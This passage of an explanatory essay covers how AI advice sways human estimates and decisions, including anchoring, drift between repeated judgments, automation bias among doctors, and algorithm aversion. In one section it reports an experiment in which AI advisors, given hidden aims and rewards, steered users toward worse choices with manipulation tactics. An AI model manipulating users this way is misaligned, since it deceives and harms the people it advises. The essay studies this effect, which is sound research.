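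Weights from different studies are also hard to compare because the weight depends on how far the suggestion is from the person's first answer. Schultze and colleagues found low weights for very distant advice and for very near advice, which people often saw no need to act on. But people kept moving further as the distance grew. Someone might move 5 points toward a suggestion 10 points away (a weight of 0.5) and 12 points toward one 40 points away (a weight of 0.3). An AI that often disagrees sharply with its users could therefore have a lower weight than one whose suggestions are close to their answers, even if it changes those answers more.

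### Second-look drift

People often change an estimate just because they make it again. Suppose the person who first said 40 would have said 44 after another look at the dots. If an AI suggests 60 in the meantime and the person ignores it, their weight of advice is still (44 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.2, even though the suggestion had no influence.

Drift goes toward the suggestion more often than away from it, because of regression to the mean, so the resulting errors tend not to cancel out. An unusually low first estimate is usually low partly by accident (perhaps the person happened to look at a blue patch), so the next estimate tends to be higher. A suggestion from any reasonable AI also tends to be higher than an unusually low estimate. The person's next estimate therefore tends to move toward the AI's answer even if they haven't seen it.

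Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, showed this by measuring conformity to ratings that nobody saw. They had 13 students rate the attractiveness of 280 faces from 1 to 8. After each rating, the computer generated a supposed group average, but the students saw only their own rating again. Yu and Chen told them that the group's rating was on the screen but invisible. Half an hour later, the students unexpectedly had to rate all the faces again. Their ratings had shifted toward the hidden group averages, and the standard analysis gave a significant conformity effect (p < 0.001).

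The effect appeared because a face first rated 8 could only receive a lower group average, and its second rating was likely to be lower anyway. When Yu and Chen controlled for the first rating, the effect disappeared.

Drift can inflate measured conformity without accounting for all of it. Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, randomly assigned 54 students either to see the group ratings or not to see them. Both sets of students shifted toward the group ratings, but those who had seen them shifted significantly more.

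A judge-advisor study of AI also needs a control group that gives a second unaided judgment. A random half of the participants estimate twice, with the same instructions and delay as the others but no suggestion in between. The computer still assigns each of them a suggestion and uses it to calculate a weight of advice, but never displays the suggestion. Any weight above zero in this group comes from drift between the two estimates.

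Simply subtracting the control group's weight would correct too much. Suppose someone would have drifted from 40 to 44 anyway, and the AI's 60 then moves them 30% of the remaining 16 points. They answer 48.8, which gives a measured weight of 0.44. Subtracting the 0.2 due to drift leaves 0.24, when the AI's actual weight was 0.3. The correct formula is

measured weight = *d* + (1 − *d*)*w*

where *d* is the share of the distance that drift covers. Solving for *w* gives (0.44 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.3. With group averages this is only approximate, since people drift by different amounts. Schnuerch and colleagues used a finer correction, in which they estimated from the control group how much a rating of each size tends to change and subtracted that from each rating in the other group.

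This control can't show whether giving a first estimate changes how people treat the suggestion, because both groups give one.

### Two alternatives to the ratio

One way to avoid drift is to ask for only one estimate. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first had a calibration group estimate various quantities without any anchor. They then took a low and a high anchor for each quantity from the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates. Other people said whether the true value was above or below one of these anchors and then gave their own estimate. The anchoring index compares the people who saw the high anchor with those who saw the low one:

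anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor)/(high anchor − low anchor)

*What have I just done?* uses one of their questions as an example, about the length of the Mississippi, with anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles. If the median estimates were 300 and 1,500 miles, the index would be (1,500 − 300)/(2,000 − 70), or 0.62. The same formula works for Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment, and for an experiment that randomly shows people a high or a low AI estimate.

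Each person answers only once, so the index can't be affected by answers drifting on a second look. The experimenter chooses the anchors, so the denominator can't come close to zero. Taking the anchors from percentiles of the calibration group's answers makes them about equally extreme on every question, so a question about miles can be compared with one about tonnes. The calibration group can also show whether the high anchor pulls more strongly than the low one, which can't be seen from the index alone. However, the index describes groups, so an experimenter can't use it to tell how far any particular person moved. Comparing novices with experts requires enough of both in each condition.

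Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, keep the first estimate but get rid of the ratio. They fit the weighted average directly to the data:

*F* = (1 − *w*)*I* + *wA* + error

The regression is "mixed-effects" because *w* has an overall average but can also vary by person and by question. If someone answered only a few questions, the model relies more on the overall average to estimate their *w*.

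A simplified version with one weight for everybody shows why this helps. The best-fitting value of *w* is the sum of (*A* − *I*)(*F* − *I*) over all cases, divided by the sum of (*A* − *I*)². This is an average of the individual ratios in which each counts in proportion to the squared distance between first estimate and suggestion. The person who went from 40 to 46 after seeing 60 has a ratio of 0.3, and the one who went from 58 to 61 after seeing 60 has a ratio of 1.5. The plain average is 0.9. The regression gives (20 × 6 + 2 × 3)/(20² + 2²) = 126/404, or 0.31, because the second person started so close to the suggestion that their ratio is weak evidence of its pull and counts for little. A case in which *I* equals *A* adds zero to both sums, so it can stay in the data.

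In a conference poster about the method, Rebholz (2023) applies it to an experiment comparing algorithmic and human advice. Laypeople gave more weight to the algorithm's advice. Experts gave less weight to advice overall and did not distinguish between the two sources. Averaging over all participants would have obscured this difference between laypeople and experts.

However, regression doesn't remove second-look drift. Any drift toward the AI's answer still adds to the estimated weight on the AI, just as it adds to the ratio.

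### How much did the AI move the pathologists?

The study by Rosbach and colleagues shows how much can depend on a second unaided judgment. Experts read patches first without the AI and then with it, which gave 560 pairs of readings. In a mixed-effects regression, the expert's own earlier reading had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. In each round, the experts read half of the patches under a 10-second countdown. The AI's weight was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it.

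To calculate the 7% rate of automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues counted a reading as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. One kind of DNA test requires at least that share of tumour cells. Experts moved to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 readings, going from correct to wrong in 38 and from wrong to correct in 29. By this count, the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the average error fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The two results are compatible because the count leaves out every change that stays on one side of 25%.

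The 7% is 38 of all 560 readings, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong. It therefore understates the chance that a wrong AI overturns a correct expert. For example, if a correct expert faced a wrong AI in 150 of the readings, that chance would be 38/150, or about 25%.

All these figures rest on the assumption that the AI caused the change between the two readings. But the experts never read the patches a second time without the AI, so nobody knows how much their readings would have changed anyway. They could have changed a lot, because estimating tumour percentages by eye is difficult. In *Automated tumor analysis for molecular profiling in lung cancer*, two pathologists independently estimated 136 slides and differed by more than 20 percentage points on 37% of them. One pathologist reading the same slide twice would probably be more consistent, but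 not perfectly so. An expert who said 24% in the first round and 26% in the second could therefore be counted as showing automation bias when the change was only ordinary variation.

Drift can also produce a large regression weight on the estimates of an AI that everyone ignores. Suppose the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points across patches, and both the experts and the AI make errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the experts' errors in the two rounds are unrelated, a regression that predicts their second unaided reading gives a weight of 0.42 to their first reading and 0.42 to the AI's estimate. The AI's estimate gets this weight because it and the expert's second reading both depend on the true percentage.

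Experts probably repeat some of their errors, for example by misjudging the same kind of cell both times. If half the variance of their errors carries over to the second round, the weights become 0.71 on their own first reading and 0.21 on the AI, even if the AI has no influence. For the AI's weight to reach the reported 0.44, its true weight would have to be about 0.29. The expert's own reading would then get about 0.51, close to the reported 0.55. These standard deviations are invented, so 0.29 is not a corrected result, but it shows that the AI's real pull could plausibly have been much smaller than 0.44.

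Rosbach and colleagues also report an average of 0.51 on the absolute-distance index. This doesn't independently confirm a weight near one half, because drift affects this index even more. If an expert's second unaided reading would typically land as close to the AI's estimate as to their own first reading, the index averages 0.5 when the AI has no influence.

The effect of time pressure is open to a similar doubt. Experts working alone were less accurate under the countdown. A less reliable first reading predicts the second less well, so the regression gives less weight to the expert's first reading and more to the AI's suggestion, even if the AI's influence stays the same. Noisier readings could therefore account for some of the rise from 0.41 to 0.48, though time pressure may well make people rely on an AI more.

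Rosbach and colleagues also compared good and bad advice. The AI's suggestion had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first reading, and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference may not mean that experts can tell good suggestions from bad ones, because the first group includes many cases in which the expert's first reading was unusually poor. A fresh reading of those patches would tend to be closer to the truth, and therefore often closer to the AI's suggestion, even if the expert never saw it.

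The AI probably had some influence, because the experts' readings became more accurate with its help, and drift alone wouldn't normally improve accuracy. Practice might, since the unaided round always came first, though the experts had two weeks to forget the patches. Having them reread a random half of the patches without the AI in the second round would have addressed both problems. Running the same regression on those unaided readings would show how much weight the AI gets when it has no influence, and comparing the errors in the two halves would separate the AI's help from practice.

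## How often do people follow an AI that is wrong?

People can change an estimate slightly just because they look at the question a second time. But a second look doesn't explain well why people would give a wrong answer just after an AI suggests it, when hardly anyone gives that answer unaided. This is the main advantage of making the AI err on purpose.

Suppose an AI tells people that the capital of Australia is Perth, when it is Canberra. If 2% of people say Perth without the AI and 30% say it with the AI, the AI added 28 percentage points. Suppose instead that the AI says Sydney, and that 40% of people say Sydney without the AI and 60% with it. Twice as many people agree with the AI as in the Perth example, but the AI added only 20 points. To measure the AI's influence, the experimenter has to subtract the percentage of people who give the same wrong answer without the AI from the percentage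 who give it with the AI.

After the subtraction, the Perth error still misled more people than the Sydney error (28 points compared with 20), but the Sydney error misled a slightly larger share of the people who could switch. Since 40% would have said Sydney anyway, only 60% could switch to it, and the 20 points are a third of that group. The 28 points for Perth are 29% of the 98% who could switch.

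Few experiments report how often unaided people give the same wrong answer as the AI. Most report accuracy, which doesn't fall when people switch from one wrong answer to another. For example, someone who would have wrongly answered Melbourne but answers Perth, also wrong, after consulting the AI has followed it without becoming less accurate.

### Film questions that the AI got wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that an AI would almost always get them wrong. People seldom write about such details online, so a language model is likely to make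 up an answer, and the one in these experiments (Step 3.5 Flash) nearly always did.

In the first experiment, people could ask the model the question directly. In the other four, they saw one of three recorded answers, chosen at random. For the pirate ship, the answers were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf.

Without the AI, people declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second. When they could ask the AI, they declined 6% and 3%. In the third experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The average was 30 without the AI and 76 with it.

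It made little difference whether people had to ask for the advice. In the fourth experiment, where they did, they declined 2% of questions instead of 32% and got 11% right instead of 28%. In the fifth, the advice appeared beside every question. People declined 1% instead of 35%, and got 7% right instead of 27%. The similarity isn't surprising, because people who had the choice asked for advice on 5.3 of the six questions on average. (These figures are for people whose pay didn't depend on their answers.)

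Marcoccia and colleagues report accuracy, not how often people copied the AI's answer, but their scoring rules allow a rough estimate. One of the three recorded answers about a cartoon turtle was "green", which they accepted as correct. One of the three about a football team's uniform was white with blue trim, and they accepted "white". Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored between 6% and 11%. People who saw the advice automatically scored 7%. If they were right 27% of the time when they didn't copy, like the people without AI, they copied on more than nine questions in ten.

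People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up an answer they would otherwise have got right. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the tool was unreliable, but the participants didn't know that. It wasn't careless to expect an AI to know the colour of a uniform. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three models failed on one question but were often right on the others.

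Paying for accuracy helped somewhat. In the last three experiments, half the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Among people with AI, payment raised accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points in each experiment. In the two experiments that reminded people of the payment before every question, it also raised the share of questions that people with AI declined, from 1–2% to 7–8%. People without AI still declined about 40%.

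Under those terms, a person should answer only if they think they are more likely right than wrong. People with AI had an average confidence of 74 even when errors cost them money, so answering nearly everything made sense given how confident they were. This may be why the incentive had so little effect, since a penalty makes people more careful about answering when they are unsure, and these people were fairly sure. In the fifth experiment, the average person with AI lost about 39 cents over the six questions under these rules, while the average person without it lost about 4 cents.

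### Reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave tested whether people follow wrong answers they could check themselves. They used seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which an answer comes to mind quickly but is wrong. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

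In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o). For each problem, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

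The 80% figure overstates the faulty chatbot's influence, because many people who gave its answer would have given the same one without it. People working alone got 54% of the problems wrong, and the test is designed so that most people who make a mistake give the same tempting answer.

Accuracy is a better measure of the chatbot's influence. People got 46% of the problems right without AI, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The chatbot's wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by 14 points, averaged over all the problems, including those on which people never opened the chat. If people did as well on those as the group without AI, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the problems where they did consult the chatbot. That is much less than 80, but it still means the chatbot spoiled more than half of the answers people would otherwise have got right on those problems.

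People were about 73 points more accurate on problems where they consulted a correct chatbot than on those where they consulted a faulty one. Chance decided whether the chatbot was right, so this gap reflects its influence. Correct answers raised accuracy by about 46 points and wrong ones lowered it by 27. Wrong answers had a smaller effect at least partly because people were already wrong so often without the chatbot.

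Shaw and Nave conclude that pay and feedback reduced cognitive surrender to the faulty chatbot. In a third experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among people who got neither pay nor feedback.

However, people with pay and feedback also did much better on their own. On a problem without the chatbot, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 42% for the others. On problems where the chatbot was set to be wrong, they were right 45.5% of the time, compared with 31%. Accuracy was therefore 19 points lower with the faulty chatbot in the motivated group and 12 points lower in the other. Relative to each group's accuracy without the chatbot, the drops were 29% and 28%. Pay and feedback evidently made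 people reason better, but there is little sign in these figures that they protected people's correct answers from a faulty AI. The comparison is rough because each person solved only one problem without the chatbot.

### Advisors with a hidden aim

An AI with an agenda can argue for its answer over a long conversation, rather than just give a wrong answer to a reasoning problem. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment in which some AI advisors had a hidden aim. Each person faced three everyday decisions, either financial (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as handling a fight with a close friend). For each decision, the researchers designed one option to be best and three to be worse.

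According to Nonalgorithmic, the conversations lasted at least ten turns, and the misaligned advisors' instructions included a score of 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular inferior option, 50 for another inferior option and 0 for the best one.

In the financial decisions, people shifted to an inferior option about 61% of the time with the advisor that had only the hidden aim, and 60% with the one that also used established manipulation tactics. In the emotional decisions, both rates were about 42%. To estimate how much these advisors changed people's choices, the rates for the neutral advisor have to be subtracted. People who talked to it shifted to an inferior option in 13% of emotional decisions and in 28% or 36% of financial ones (the paper's results and abstract give different figures).

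The comparison with a neutral advisor shows how much the advisor's aim mattered, but not what people would have chosen with no advisor. The neutral advisor also influenced people's choices, mostly in the opposite direction from the two misaligned advisors. In the financial decisions, 32% of its users' choices shifted to the best option, compared with about 5% for the misaligned advisors. Some of the gap between the groups therefore arose because the misaligned advisors' users didn't receive the neutral advisor's good advice.

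The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. According to Nonalgorithmic, the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026 puts the shift at up to 38 points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. The earlier version implies about 30 points for both. These figures are large, but the decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, were hypothetical, and participants lost no money if they chose wrongly.

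Among people who discussed financial decisions, 13% of those with the first misaligned advisor mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, as did 29% of those whose advisor used manipulation tactics. The tactics may have added so little because they made the ulterior motive easier to notice. Most people still called both advisors helpful.

### Doctors who receive a wrong diagnosis

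Doctors can check an AI's answer against their own medical knowledge. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors make the same mistake as an AI when they can't see its answer. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In about half, chosen at random, the doctors saw a running list of possible diagnoses from an AI assistant. In the rest, the assistant still produced its list, but the doctors couldn't see it.

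When the assistant was wrong, 56% of the diagnoses from doctors who saw its suggestions matched its wrong answer, compared with 39% from doctors who didn't see them. Seeing the suggestions therefore added about 17 points, and more than two thirds of the agreement would probably have occurred anyway.

The 39% is high because the assistant knew only what it heard in the consultation and the cases were unusually difficult. If the doctor failed to ask about a revealing symptom, the assistant lacked that information too. Under these conditions, a doctor and an AI will often make the same mistake independently.

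The 17-point difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the data are compatible with anything from no influence to a strong one. At least one author is affiliated with the system's manufacturer. Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it, though they had no reference works in either case.

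Other trials find larger effects, but with a different comparison. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's real recommendations, while the rest could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of participants in both groups used the recommendations, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

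The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with sound advice and 76% with partly flawed advice. The flawed advice had errors in only three of the six cases, so if those errors did not affect the other three, accuracy fell by about 29 points in the cases that had them. Every doctor had access to the AI's recommendations, so this drop combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial also can't show whether the training helped, since every doctor had it.

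In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4's own errors rather than planting any. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. The radiologists agreed with 25% to 31% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when it gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, and with 30% when it explained its reasoning step by step. When it listed five possible diagnoses, they agreed with a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time.

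The AI's accuracy also depended on the format. Its first choice was wrong in 7 of the 20 cases when it gave a list, and its diagnosis was wrong in 4 when it reasoned step by step. The radiologists therefore saw different wrong diagnoses in the two formats. They may have followed wrong lists more often because lists look thorough, or because some of the wrong diagnoses in them were more plausible. The rates at which radiologists followed wrong advice also include those who would have made the same mistake alone.

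### Why the rates differ

The table compares error rates with and without the wrong advice. Only the film, reasoning and primary care studies compare wrong advice with no AI advice. The pathologists' 7% is not in the table because it is a share of all readings.

| Study | Task | Errors without the wrong advice | Errors with it | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Film details, advice displayed | 38% | 92% | None |
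| Marcoccia and colleagues | Film details, advice displayed | 34% | 79% | 10 cents gained or lost per answer |
| Shaw and Nave | Reasoning problems, advice optional | 58% | 69% | None |
| Shaw and Nave | Reasoning problems, advice optional | 36% | 55% | 20 cents and a lottery entry per correct answer, plus feedback |
| Sabour and colleagues | Financial decisions | 28–36% (neutral advisor) | 60–62% | Hypothetical |
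| Sabour and colleagues | Emotional decisions | 13% (neutral advisor) | 42% | Hypothetical |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Primary care, same wrong diagnosis as the AI | 39% | 56% | Simulated patients |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* | Six written cases, three with flawed advice | 9.5% (sound advice) | 24% | Fictitious patients |

For the film questions, "I don't know" doesn't count as an error. This is one reason errors rose so much with the AI, since most people who would have declined to answer gave a wrong answer instead. Forcing everyone to guess would have raised the unaided error rate to perhaps 70% and made the AI look much less harmful.

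The difficulty of the task probably matters most. People who can't remember a turtle have no answer of their own, like the analysts in the Anthropic trial who had no view on weighting farms. On Asch's easy line judgments, however, a single opponent led people to answer wrongly less than 4% of the time. But people also make more mistakes on their own when a task is hard, so they would agree with a wrong AI more often even if it influenced them no more than on an easy task.

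People also defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. But they may not check an answer even when it is easy to do so. Adding $1.10 and 10 cents to check an answer takes a few seconds, yet people accepted most of the wrong answers to reasoning problems of this type. They presumably saw no reason to check an answer that already looked right.

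Pay had different effects in the two studies that tried it. On the film questions with displayed advice, people using the AI lost 73% of the correct answers they would have given alone, and pay reduced this to 47%. On the reasoning problems, the share lost stayed just under 30% with pay and feedback. The results may differ because effort improves reasoning but doesn't help people recall a film they haven't seen. Paid participants in the film study could improve mainly by trusting the AI less, while those in the reasoning study could also think harder, with or without the chatbot.

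Expertise offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers were accurate 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%, though some of that drop may again be due to the absence of good advice.

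Specialists may also gain less when the AI is right. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Specialists may rely less on the AI, or they may already know what it tells them.

Time pressure had little effect on how often people followed wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with 30 seconds per problem followed 72% of the chatbot's wrong answers, and people with unlimited time followed 75%. The time limit lowered accuracy whether or not people had the chatbot. Without the chatbot, accuracy fell from 47% to 33%. Consulting a chatbot takes time, so a deadline may discourage both careful thought and use of the AI. The result might be different if the AI's answer were already on the screen.

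### From planted errors to everyday use

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than most people's assistants are. It erred on nearly all of the film questions, half of the reasoning problems and 12 of the last 40 mammograms. These errors may have made people more suspicious than they would be of a tool that is usually right. The mammogram study tried to prevent this by making the first ten suggestions correct. Users of a good assistant might see hundreds of correct answers before the first wrong one, and could well be less vigilant by then. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

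On the other hand, real errors are not spread evenly over easy and hard questions. An AI probably errs more often on cases with misleading symptoms, where doctors also err. People will then often agree with the wrong AI, but many of them would have been wrong anyway, as in the primary care study. When a researcher plants errors in cases that doctors usually get right, the wrong advice can change more correct answers to wrong ones. The same following rate would do less additional harm in a clinic where the AI and the doctors tend to fail on the same patients.

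How often people follow a wrong AI is also weak evidence of whether access to it hurts them overall. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong. If people kept responding in the same way, a chatbot would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than 36% of the time, and most assistants would easily exceed that rate. But average accuracy counts every error equally, and some errors, such as a missed cancer, matter much more than others.

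There is less evidence from ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study of software that reads electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the software's mistaken diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. That quarter is lower than most of the rates from planted errors, perhaps because the patients were real and a doctor can inspect the tracing. But it is a raw agreement rate, so it includes clinicians who would have misread the tracing without the software.

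## Is it anchoring, trust in the AI or social pressure?

Planted errors and randomised suggestions can show that an AI influenced people, but not why. An experimenter can find out by removing one possible cause at a time and measuring how much of the influence remains.

In the dots case, people who saw the AI's estimate of 70 answered 65 instead of 60. Suppose another group sees the same 70 but reads that the program crashed and printed a random number, and this group answers 62. Anchoring, which doesn't depend on believing the number, would then account for about 2 of the 5 points, and the other 3 would come from trust, social pressure or both.

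### Advice that people know is useless

Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, ran four experiments of this kind with advice in general rather than AI advice. People systematically moved their estimates toward the advice even when told it was useless. Some might have done this on purpose, thinking that even poor advice could help a little, but the effect persisted after the researchers controlled for how much people intended to use the advice.

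The experiments also indicated that this unintended pull doesn't depend on the quality of the advice. If that is right, useless advice can serve as a baseline for measuring trust. Suppose people give a weight of 0.1 to useless advice and 0.4 to advice from a good source. Anchoring accounts for 0.1 in both cases, so the remaining 0.3 comes from something else, such as belief in the source. If anchoring were stronger for good advice, this subtraction would count some of its effect as trust.

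The result gives some support to anchoring, which had looked doubtful because several experiments with dice and spreadsheets failed to find it. The results may differ because even bad advice is an answer to the question, while a die roll is unrelated to it. People may also doubt that an experimenter would show them useless advice. In that case, some of the advice's influence would still come from the information people think it contains.

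People's answers may also drift because they consider the question a second time. An experimenter could rule this out by randomly assigning people to be told that a broken program printed either 70 or 30, since the drift would be the same in both groups.

Psychologists' two main accounts of anchoring both predict that useless advice will shift people's answers, so these experiments don't favour either. The accounts differ on what should weaken the effect. If people adjust away from the number but stop too soon, getting them to keep adjusting should reduce it. If the number makes them think mainly of facts that fit it, listing reasons why it could be wrong should reduce it. The second account also predicts, for example, that a pathologist who has seen an estimate of 70% tumour will notice more features that look like tumour, as well as writing down a higher number.

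### The same advice under a different label

People may give an algorithm's advice little weight because they are overconfident in their own judgment, rather than because they distrust algorithms. *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms* (Bogert, 2021) makes this objection to much of the earlier research, which measured how far people moved toward an algorithm's advice but not toward other people's. Bogert's experiments gave everyone identical advice and attributed it either to an algorithm or to a crowd of people. Overconfidence should reduce the weight on both equally, so a difference between them comes from the stated source.

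The experiments covered an estimation task with a correct answer, a creative task, and a decision about whether to grant a suspect bail. As the estimation task became harder, people relied more on the algorithm relative to the crowd. People give more weight to advice that they think comes from many individuals, so an algorithm that influences them more than a crowd does would probably also influence them more than a single stranger would.

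*Social influences in the digital era* (Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini, 2022) compared the influence of an AI with that of one other person. In the first experiment, 156 people estimated the number of white dots, from 138 to 288, in pictures shown for seven seconds. They then saw each picture again, followed by two estimates, one supposedly from an AI and one supposedly from a human, and gave a new estimate. Of the two estimates they saw, one was always 15% too high and the other 15% too low. The high estimate was attributed to the AI for a random half of the participants and to the human for the rest.

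Swapping the labels matters because people may have a baseline bias. Suppose a picture has 200 dots and everyone answers 180 regardless of the estimates they see. When the AI's estimate is 230 and the human's is 170, the answers are 50 from the AI's and 10 from the human's. Swapping the labels reverses these distances. Across both labelings, the average distance is 30 for each source, so people's tendency to underestimate doesn't make either look more influential.

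People's answers were closer to the AI's estimates than to the human's. In a second experiment, 102 people rated how well concepts fitted evocative images. Each image came with two concepts, one supposedly suggested by an AI and the other by a human. This time people conformed more to the human.

Anchoring can't explain why the label mattered, since both labels came with equally extreme numbers. The reversal fits informational conformity better, because people plausibly expect a machine to count better and a person to interpret images better. However, participants saw both sources at once, and on the dots task the two always disagreed, so a slight preference for the AI could decide which estimate someone leaned toward. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an AI alone would move people further than a person alone.

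People can respond differently to two labels even when both describe software. In *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in which people consistently preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot". A result obtained with one label may therefore not hold for the other.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

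Psychologists have suspected since at least the 1950s that people prefer human advice to a formula's, even though formulas are often better. A review of 136 studies found algorithms about 10% more accurate than human judgment on average. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" after finding that people avoided an algorithm once they had seen it make mistakes. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation". Most of the decision-making experts they surveyed had expected people to respond more to human advice.

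These findings conflict less than you would expect from their names. As Bogert points out, people in the 2015 experiments preferred the algorithm until they saw it err. Aversion also appeared in tasks such as recommending jokes or predicting who would enjoy a date, where people may think a machine lacks the necessary understanding. The reversal in Riva and colleagues' experiments fits this pattern.

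Studies also differed in whether they asked people which advisor they would choose or measured how far people moved toward advice they had already received. This matters because the same people could easily look averse to AI in a survey and appreciative of it in an experiment. In the three experiments of *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), for example, 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional, with money at stake. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. Yet when people could choose their advisor, most chose the professional.

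Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, compared whose advice people prefer with whose advice influences them in three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. Antipov (2026) describes the design in *Ненавидите нейросети?*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab. People first said whether they preferred financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then decided how much to invest, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI, and could change the amount. They could win or lose real money. In all three experiments, people gave the AI's advice about as much weight as the human's.

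Most of these people did not strongly dislike AI. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), a conference poster about two of the experiments, reports an average preference of 56.78 in the first, on a scale where 0 meant a strong preference for AI, 50 indifference and 100 a strong preference for a human. The difference from 50 was statistically significant, but it is so small that it is weak evidence that people would ignore an AI. Those who did have a strong preference gave more weight to advice from the kind of advisor they preferred.

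The poster gives an average weight of advice of 0.43. Some of that may be second-look drift, since people made every decision twice. But drift should be about the same whichever advisor people had, so it can't easily explain why the weights were equal. The second experiment, with 578 people, was also large enough that a large effect of the label would probably have shown up. If half of them had each kind of advisor and people's average weights had a standard deviation of 0.3 (an assumed figure), the margin of error for the difference would be about 0.05.

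In one of the experiments, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human advisor but were no less influenced by the AI's advice. People can distrust AI because of its effect on jobs or privacy and still think its investment advice is sound, so this result doesn't show that trust is irrelevant or that the AI's numbers work as anchors. Musso and Kappes similarly suggest that people's reasons for disliking the technology may have little to do with how they judge a specific piece of advice.

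*Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) likewise found that stated preferences didn't predict how people used advice about geopolitical events. People said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. Asking people whether they trust AI is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how much it influences them.

### When a change of source changes nothing

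Human and AI advice could have equal influence for at least three reasons. People may trust both equally, they may judge the advice by its content, or anchoring may pull them toward any number. To test for anchoring, a third group could receive openly useless advice. If they also gave it a weight of 0.43, anchoring would be the natural explanation, while a weight near zero would rule it out.

A label can also have no effect because people don't notice it. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, describes a German experiment in which an AI label on a short nutrition text made no meaningful difference to readers' ratings. Only about 42% of the people who read the labelled text reported that it had mentioned a source. If only those readers could respond to the label, a 10-point effect among them would appear as 4.2 points in the full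 group. Experimenters therefore need to check that people remember who gave the advice, preferably after they answer, so that the check doesn't draw attention to the label.

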